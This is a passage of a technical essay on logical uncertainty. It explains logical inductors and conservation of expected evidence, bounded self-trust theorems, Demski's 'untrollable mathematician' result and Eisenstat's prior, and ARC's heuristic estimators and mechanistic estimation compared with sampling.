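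A deferral function f must satisfy f(n) > n, and computing f(n) must take time at most polynomial in f(n). It could be n + 1 or 2ⁿ, or grow much faster. The time limit gives a trader on day f(n) enough time to recognise that this is the day to return to φₙ.

For example, let φₙ be the sentence "digit number Ack(n, n) of pi is a 7", where Ack is the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that nobody could write out even Ack(4, 4) in full. The sentences are short, so the sequence is efficiently computable. If no strategy open to the traders can pick out places where sevens are more or less common than one in ten, the inductor's price for φₙ on day n tends to 0.1.

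Now let f(n) be n plus the number of steps some fixed program takes to compute the digit. This is a deferral function, since one can find f(n) by running the program and counting its steps. By day f(n) there is time to compute the digit, so by provability induction the price of φₙ will then be close to 1 if the digit is a 7 and close to 0 otherwise. On day n the reasoner can't tell which, and by Theorem 4.12.2 its expectation of that later price must also tend to 0.1.

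The proof starts from the reasoner's knowledge of its present prices. PA proves what any finished computation printed, including the computation of today's prices. In every world consistent with PA, the actual price of φₙ and the variable "today's price of φₙ" therefore have the same value. If the reasoner's expectation of the variable kept differing from the price, a trader could profit from the difference. So

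Pₙ(φₙ) ≈ₙ Eₙ("Pₙ(φₙ)").

The same reasoning works on day f(n), when the later price has become the present one. Let Gₙ be the gap between two things: a variable that is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if not, and the price of φₙ on day f(n). On day f(n), the expectation of Gₙ is close to 0. A further theorem, "preemptive learning", brings this back to day n. It gives

lim inf Eₙ(Gₙ) = lim inf sup Eₖ(Gₙ),

where the supremum is over all days k from n onwards and the lower limits are taken as n grows. Since day f(n) is one of those days, the right side is at least 0, and so the expected gap on day n can't keep falling noticeably below 0. The matching theorem for upper limits stops it from staying noticeably above 0.

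The argument for this uses the two-ticket bet again, this time made by a trader with limited computing power. If the expected later price were 10 cents above the present price for infinitely many n, the trader could buy φₙ, sell a contract that pays the later price, and reverse both trades on day f(n) for a profit of nearly 10 cents. The contract is a bundle of small shares in sentences of the form "the later price is above i/n". If the trader finishes each round before starting another, its risk stays limited while its profit grows without bound.

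### A sentence about its own price

Skyrms derived conservation from strong self-trust, which in the present notation would be

Pₙ(φₙ | Pₘ(φₙ) = p) = p.

A logical inductor can't satisfy strong self-trust for every sentence. Let φₙ be the sentence "the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be below 0.5". (Gödel's diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to itself like this.) Given that the later price will be at least 0.5, φₙ is certainly false, so its probability is 0, but strong self-trust would require at least 0.5. Given any lower price, such as 0.3, φₙ is certainly true, so its probability is 1, but strong self-trust would require 0.3.

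Any reasoner that understands φₙ should reject strong self-trust here, not just a logical inductor. Skyrms's derivation requires the reasoner to be coherent and to know its own later credence exactly, and no credence in φₙ can satisfy both requirements. If a coherent reasoner were certain that its credence on that day would be 0.3, it would conclude that φₙ was true, so its credence would have to be 1. If it were certain that its credence would be 0.6, it would conclude that φₙ was false, so its credence would have to be 0. A logical inductor avoids the contradiction because it can estimate its own prices only to within a margin, although the margin shrinks over time.

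Garrabrant and colleagues prove that if the nth sentence in a sequence is equivalent to "my price on day n is below p", its price on day n tends to p as n grows. They ask the reader to imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner and the claim "you will assign this claim a probability below 80 per cent at 10 a.m. tomorrow". A reader who became confident of the claim would then have reason to doubt it, and doubting it would give them reason to become confident again. As ten o'clock approached, their credence would move so close to 80 per cent that they couldn't tell whether the scanner would show it to be below that figure.

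The price of the sentence about day f(n) therefore tends to 0.5 on that day. PA can prove what the price will be, so the reasoner's expectation of it on day n also tends to 0.5. By Theorem 4.12.2, the sentence's price on day n must also tend to 0.5. The later price might be 0.49999, making the sentence true, or 0.50001, making it false, and the traders can't predict which. Conservation still holds because it restricts only the average over possible later prices, while strong self-trust restricts each of them separately.

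### Trust with a margin

A weaker form of self-trust does hold. It replaces the sharp condition "the later price is above p" with a gradual one. For a small positive number δ, let Ind_δ(x > y) be 0 if x is at most y, 1 if x is more than y + δ, and (x − y)/δ in between. Let 1(φ) be the variable that is 1 if φ is true and 0 if it is false. Theorem 4.12.4 takes a deferral function f, an efficiently computable sequence of sentences φₙ, and an efficiently computable sequence of positive rational margins δₙ. It also takes rational probabilities pₙ, which may depend continuously on the market's prices. With Iₙ short for Ind_δ(Pₘ(φₙ) > pₙ), where δ = δₙ and m = f(n), the theorem is

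Eₙ("1(φₙ) × Iₙ") ≳ₙ pₙ × Eₙ("Iₙ").

The sign ≳ₙ means that the left side may fall short of the right only by an amount that tends to 0. Dividing by the expectation of Iₙ shows, roughly, that today's credence in φₙ, given that the later price will be above pₙ, is at least pₙ. So a reasoner that now considers φₙ unlikely should still give it a probability of at least about 0.95, conditional on later pricing it above 0.95. This interpretation requires that the probability of the condition not tend to 0 as n grows, since otherwise both sides tend to 0 and the inequality holds trivially.

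The theorem holds for the self-referential sentence. With a threshold of 0.45 and a margin of 0.01, the later price of about 0.5 easily meets the condition, and today's credence is also about 0.5, which is above the required 0.45. With a threshold of 0.5, φₙ is false whenever Iₙ is above 0, so the left side tends to 0. The right side must then also tend to 0, which means the reasoner comes to expect that the later price will not visibly exceed 0.5.

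Theorem 4.12.3 comes closer to strong self-trust. Let wₘ be a weight between 0 and 1 that depends continuously on the prices up to day m. Then

Eₙ("Xₙ × wₘ") ≈ₙ Eₙ("Eₘ(Xₙ) × wₘ").

If Xₙ is 1(φₙ), the weight can be chosen to be positive only when the later price of φₙ is between 0.69 and 0.71. If a price in that range remains a real possibility as n grows, today's credence in φₙ, weighted towards those cases, must fall in the same range, up to a vanishing error. The reasoner therefore trusts its later credence when it knows roughly what that credence will be, but it need not when it knows the exact value.

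In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) use a related inequality, about choices instead of credences, to prove that a certain kind of agent has no reason to modify itself. They assume that the agent expects the action it will later select as best to do at least as well as the best action it could specify now, and they call this assumption "rather strong". They take logical induction as the starting point for a more realistic theorem, but argue that it needs further conditions.

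### Eventually, and for which reasoner

For any tolerance, these theorems guarantee a day after which the two sides stay that close along the chosen sequence, but they don't specify the day. If we replace a logical inductor's prices on the first million days with arbitrary numbers, it is still a logical inductor. On any of those days, it could assign credence 0.1 to a particular digit of pi being a 7 while expecting to assign 0.3 the next day. The theorems therefore guarantee nothing about a particular sentence on a particular day. They also allow a different sentence to go wrong every day, as long as no efficient program can list those sentences.

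A better algorithm could not remove this limitation altogether. Garrabrant and colleagues show that no computable function can give, for every theorem φ and every tolerance ε, a day after which the price of φ stays above 1 − ε. Such a function would let us decide whether PA proves any given sentence. We could search for a proof while also computing the sentence's prices. If PA proves the sentence, the search will find a proof. If it doesn't, the price settles below 1, so for some small enough ε we will eventually see a price at or below 1 − ε after the day the function gives, and we will know that there is no proof. But no program can decide provability in PA, so no such function exists.

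The theorems also concern a mathematically defined sequence of prices, not a physical computer's output. If a cosmic ray flips a bit in the machine on day f(n), its output may differ from Pₘ(φₙ), and the reasoner has no more reason to trust that output than to trust the effects of Christensen's drug. The theorems don't settle whether a given machine has run the program correctly.

A logical inductor also doesn't have to trust other logical inductors, even ones that have been running for far longer. On sentences that PA eventually proves or refutes, all their prices converge to the truth, and a good record may give one inductor a reason to follow another. But if PA leaves a sentence undecided, no proof will ever show which of two inductors was closer to the truth. The criterion keeps both limiting prices strictly between 0 and 1 but doesn't require them to agree.

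## Exact conservation at every step: updating on proofs and heuristic estimates

A logical inductor satisfies conservation of expected evidence only in the limit, so it can violate the principle on any particular day. A reasoner that used Bayes' rule to update on each proof would satisfy it every day. Such a reasoner starts with a probability for every sentence of arithmetic, and when someone proves a theorem t, it changes its credence in any other sentence x to P(x|t). Abram Demski explored this approach because he wanted a reasoner to respond to proofs in ways that its earlier self would endorse.

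No program can compute starting probabilities that are coherent with all of PA. But a program can compute probabilities that respect "and", "or" and "not", which truth tables can check, and deriving conservation of expected evidence requires nothing more. A reasoner that starts with these probabilities gives the negation of a theorem of PA some probability, so it has something to learn from the proof. Its expected later credence equals its present credence exactly, for every theorem and at every step. Yet in 2018 Demski proved that someone who tells this reasoner only theorems can push its credence in an uncertain sentence as close to 0 or 1 as they like, which he calls "trollability" in *An Untrollable Mathematician*.

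### Halving the odds

People often lower their credence in a claim when they learn that it has a surprising consequence. For example, the axiom of choice implies that one can cut a ball into finitely many pieces and reassemble them into two balls of the original size (the Banach–Tarski paradox). Someone who hears this may come to doubt the axiom. A troll can exploit this reaction because every sentence has consequences in PA that the reasoner hasn't yet recognised.

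Let x be any sentence with a credence strictly between 0 and 1, and suppose the reasoner gives no theorem probability 0. The proof, which Demski credits mainly to Scott Garrabrant, begins by showing that some theorem t has P(t|x) of at most 1/2. If every theorem had a probability above 1/2 given x, every refutable sentence would have a probability below 1/2, because its negation is a theorem. A program could then use these probabilities to sort theorems from refutable sentences, which no program can do.

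Since t is a theorem, so is "x implies t", which is false only if x is true and t is false. Learning it eliminates the possibility "x and not-t" and nothing else. The part of x that remains has probability P(x)P(t|x), at most half of P(x), while not-x loses nothing. So the odds of x, meaning P(x)/P(not-x), fall by at least half:

new odds = P(t|x) × old odds.

Suppose P(x) = 0.5 and P(t|x) = 0.5. The reasoner gives probability 0.25 to "x and t", 0.25 to "x and not-t", and 0.5 to not-x. Learning "x implies t" rules out "x and not-t", so the probability of x becomes 0.25/0.75 = 1/3. Learning that "x implies t" is false would make x certain. The expected later credence in x is therefore 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, which equals the original credence, as the law requires.

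The new credences still respect "and", "or" and "not", so the troll can find another theorem and halve the odds again. Ten such theorems reduce the credence from 0.5 to at most 1/1025. The troll can raise the credence by doing the same to not-x, and about twenty theorems will take it from 1/1025 to 1024/1025. If PA leaves x undecided, the troll can keep moving the credence up and down forever. If PA settles x, the reasoner may be almost certain of the wrong answer until it sees the proof.

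Demski showed that the reasoner can't protect itself by predicting the troll either, even though a theorem it already expects hardly changes its credences. Suppose the troll goes through all the theorems t₁, t₂, t₃, … in a fixed order and proves "x implies t₁", "x implies t₂" and so on. After n steps, it has multiplied the odds of x by P(t₁ and … and tₙ | x). If this number didn't tend to 0, then after conditioning on enough of the theorems, the reasoner would give all the rest together a probability above 1/2, given x. A program could again use the reasoner's credences to sort theorems from refutable sentences, which is impossible. So the odds must tend to 0, even if the reasoner has far more computing power than the troll.

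The reasoner is still certain that its credences will settle, like the Bayesian who had ruled out a fair coin. It makes a similar mistake by giving probability zero to the possibility that all the theorems of PA are true.

### Selected theorems

The troll succeeds by choosing which theorems to reveal. Suppose the reasoner considers x and t independent, each with probability 0.5. Learning "x implies t" lowers its credence in x to 1/3, but then learning t would return it to 0.5. The troll therefore proves "x implies t" and withholds the stronger theorem, t.

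The reasoner conditions on the truth of what it hears, but not on the fact that someone chose to tell it. Demski reports a colleague's comparison with a pit of coloured balls. If someone shows you a series of blue balls, what you should conclude about the pit depends on whether they are picking at random. The law holds however the theorems are picked, because it applies to each one separately.

The problem can arise even without an ill-intentioned person. Demski's main worry was that the reasoner's own theorem prover might happen to find proofs in a misleading order. He had also shown that conditioning on "t is provable" instead of on t doesn't solve the problem.

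Sam Eisenstat found a solution, which Demski presents in *An Untrollable Mathematician*. Every sentence s has a positive weight μ(s), and the weights add up to 1. The reasoner imagines that nature draws sentences one at a time according to these weights, redrawing whenever a sentence contradicts the earlier ones by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Its credence in x is the probability that x appears somewhere in the sequence. Demski had already proposed a prior of this kind, and Eisenstat treated the sequence as the order in which the reasoner hears the sentences. When it hears t, it conditions on "t came next", which is stronger than t alone. Conservation still holds exactly, because the present credence is an average over all the sentences that might come next.

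Suppose nothing the reasoner has heard proves or refutes x by the rules for "and", "or" and "not". Nature draws x next with probability at least μ(x), so the credence in x can't fall below μ(x). By the same argument, it can't rise above 1 − μ(not-x). If μ(x) and μ(not-x) are both 0.01, the credence stays between 0.01 and 0.99 however many theorems the troll proves.

The credences also converge. Suppose no announcement ever settles x. Choose a finite set of sentences, including x and not-x, with so much of the total weight that nature will almost certainly draw x or not-x before anything outside the set. The credence in x then depends almost entirely on which combinations of truth values remain possible for the sentences in the set. There are finitely many combinations, and announcements can rule them out but never restore them, so after some day the remaining combinations stay the same and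 the credence hardly moves. A large enough set makes the remaining movement as small as one likes. The limit depends on which sentences nature eventually announces, but not on their order, and if these include every theorem of PA, the limit is coherent with PA.

One reader objected that this protects very few sentences. Since the weights add up to 1, fewer than a hundred sentences can have a weight above 0.01. For any given size of swing, the minimum protects only finitely many sentences, and a troll may be able to push the rest back and forth many times before they settle. The reasoner also never learns that the troll is selecting what it sees. Even after a long run of theorems chosen to discredit x, it still expects nature to draw the next sentence using the same weights. *Further Progress on a Bayesian Version of Logical Uncertainty* adds checks to the prior besides the one for contradictions,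 such as one that makes the reasoner trust a particular program's output.

Demski later decided that his requirement was too strong. Strong self-trust forces the credence in x after a proof of t to equal the old P(x|t) only if the reasoner knows in advance exactly how it will respond to the proof. A bounded reasoner may not know this, so it can trust its later credences without using Bayes' rule to reach them.

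### Estimates from arguments

Christiano and colleagues look for an exact law that doesn't depend on a prior over sentences. They study a hypothetical algorithm called a heuristic estimator, which takes a mathematical expression Y and a set of arguments Π and returns an estimate G(Y|Π). The estimator only assesses the arguments it receives, much as a proof checker checks proofs without searching for them.

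The arguments do not have to be proofs. By the prime number theorem, about one in N whole numbers near eᴺ is prime. So if N is a billion, there should be about 1,000 primes between eᴺ and eᴺ + 1000N. One can be confident that the number is between 500 and 2,000, although proving it might take an impossibly long search.

Christiano and colleagues want the estimator to be unable to predict its own errors. Their most direct version of this is *iterated estimation*. If Π′ is a subset of the arguments in Π, then

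G(G(Y|Π) | Π′) = G(Y|Π′).

Unlike the theorems about logical inductors, this has to hold exactly, for every expression and every set of arguments. In the example of the sum of the twenty square-root digits, a proof of the first digit would raise the estimate from 90 to 90.5. Suppose we ask the estimator what its estimate would be after being given that proof, but don't give it the proof as an argument. It must still return 90, without using the text of the proof contained in the question. Once it has the proof as an argument, its estimate of its next estimate must be 90.5, whatever the second digit turns out to be.

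A second property, *error orthogonality*, concerns correlations. For any expressions X and Y, and any subsets Π₁ and Π₂ of Π,

G((Y − G(Y|Π)) × G(X|Π₁) | Π₂) = 0.

The estimator should expect its error in estimating Y from all of Π to be uncorrelated with any estimate it could make from only some of Π. Otherwise it could improve its estimate of Y by adding a multiple of that other estimate. Logical inductors have a similar property in the limit, with a continuous function of later prices in place of the other estimate.

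Error orthogonality applies only when Π₁ is a subset of Π. For example, let X be the first of the twenty digits, and suppose Π is empty but Π₁ contains the proof of that digit. Before seeing the proof, the estimator should expect the error in its estimate of 90 to be correlated with the digit, since a high digit makes a high total more likely. The left side is then 8.25, the variance of a random digit.

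Christiano and colleagues have two worries about these properties. One is that an estimator could satisfy iterated estimation by a trick. When asked to estimate G(Y|Π) from a smaller set Π′, it could recognise the form of the question and return G(Y|Π′), which would satisfy the law without making it any better at estimating. They leave open whether the trick would still work if the estimator also had to respect proofs and make its estimate of a sum equal the sum of its estimates of the terms.

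The other worry is that the properties are hard to use in designing an estimator. Even their simplest consequences are about expressions that contain the estimator's own code, so they give little guidance on what the estimator should return for an ordinary sum or product.

### Accuracy over a distribution

To avoid self-reference, Christiano and colleagues replace the estimator's view of its own errors with an average over many problems. Choose a probability distribution over expressions Y, and let X be some quantity that helps to predict Y. An estimator f is X-accurate if

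E[(Y − f(Y)) × X] = 0,

where E is an ordinary average over the distribution. If X is always 1, this means that f is right on average. If X is f itself, the estimator is "self-accurate", and multiplying its estimates by a constant can't improve them. In general, X-accuracy means that adding a multiple of X to f can't reduce its mean squared error.

For example, let Y = 2a + 3b, where a and b are independent draws from the standard normal distribution. The estimator f = 3b is right on average and self-accurate, but it isn't a-accurate, because its error is 2a and the average of 2a × a is 2.

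Linear regression can combine several predictors into an estimator that is accurate for all of them. Christiano and colleagues tested whether this is practical on the expected product of n jointly normal variables with mean zero. This expectation is a sum over all the ways of dividing the variables into pairs. Each such division, called a pairing, contributes the product of its pairs' covariances. Four variables have three pairings, but twenty have more than 650 million. A heuristic argument might cover a subset of the pairings whose sum is easy to compute.

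Suppose two arguments each cover three pairings and share one of them. Adding their sums would count the shared pairing twice. If the covariances are independent draws from the standard normal distribution, regression gives each sum a weight of 3/4. If the arguments shared no pairings, each weight would be 1, and if they covered the same three pairings, weights of 1/2 would work. So finding the weights requires knowing how many pairings the arguments share.

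Christiano and colleagues prove that counting shared pairings is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions to any problem whose solutions are easy to check. They turn a logical formula into two sets of pairings. One represents all the ways of assigning truth values to the formula's variables, and the other represents the ways of satisfying each of its clauses. The number of pairings the two sets share is the number of assignments that satisfy the whole formula. Computing an accurate linear estimator is therefore #P-hard. They conjecture that no efficient method of any kind can combine such arguments accurately.

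Approximate accuracy is easier to achieve, by drawing random pairings from one argument and counting how many belong to the other. But the time this takes can grow exponentially when the arguments overlap almost completely, and Christiano and colleagues don't know how to avoid this growth while keeping the estimator approximately self-accurate.

They also studied the permanent of an n × n matrix, which is the sum of the products of every set of n entries with one from each row and column. Simple estimates of it use the row sums, the column sums and the sum of the whole matrix. Regression combines these estimates accurately, but it can give a negative answer for a matrix with no negative entries, whose permanent can't be negative.

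A more natural combination multiplies the row estimate by the column estimate and divides by the whole-matrix estimate. For the matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the three estimates are 10.5, 12 and 12.5, so the formula gives 10.08. The true permanent is 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. The formula is never negative for such matrices, but it fails the tests of accuracy. Christiano and colleagues conclude that accuracy is not an adequate substitute for the original properties, partly because the choice of distribution seems arbitrary. They have not found a satisfactory replacement.

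A heuristic estimator can also be misled by someone who, like the troll, selects which evidence to reveal. In the square-root example, revealing only the first and fourth digits, 5 and 9, would raise the estimate to 14 + 18 × 4.5 = 95, although the true total is 78. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether the estimator should detect such cherry-picking. They suggest penalising arguments for each computation they contain, which would help in searching for good arguments but wouldn't stop a bad one from misleading the estimator.

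### Competing with sampling

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* set a more concrete goal for this line of research. An estimator should predict the average output of a computation at least as accurately as random sampling could in the same time, but do so "mechanistically", by deducing the answer from the structure of the computation. On a single problem, an explanation could meet this standard by just stating the answer, so the standard requires accuracy on average over many randomly chosen versions of the problem. This standard limits the size of the estimator's errors but doesn't require them to be unpredictable to the estimator.

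The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* uses an example to contrast sampling with mechanistic estimation. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. If the scores of a thousand numbers add up to 40, sampling gives an estimate of 40/1000 = 0.04. A mechanistic estimator that treats the scores as uncorrelated gives 40/2³⁰, because its estimate of the average for the unchecked numbers stays at zero. *A Mike's-Eye View* acknowledges that the researchers have no clear definition of "mechanistic".

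In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) met the new standard for a class of neural networks with random weights. Their method calculates the means, covariances and higher-order statistics of each layer from those of the layer before, without running any inputs through the network. They proved that, for networks of fixed depth with polynomial activation functions, the method can reach a given small error faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling.

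The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* returns to permanents, among other problems. If every entry of the matrix is randomly 1 or −1, it is trivial to match the performance of sampling, because the products summed in the permanent are uncorrelated. If the entries are randomly 0 or 1, the paper's method still performs worse than sampling.
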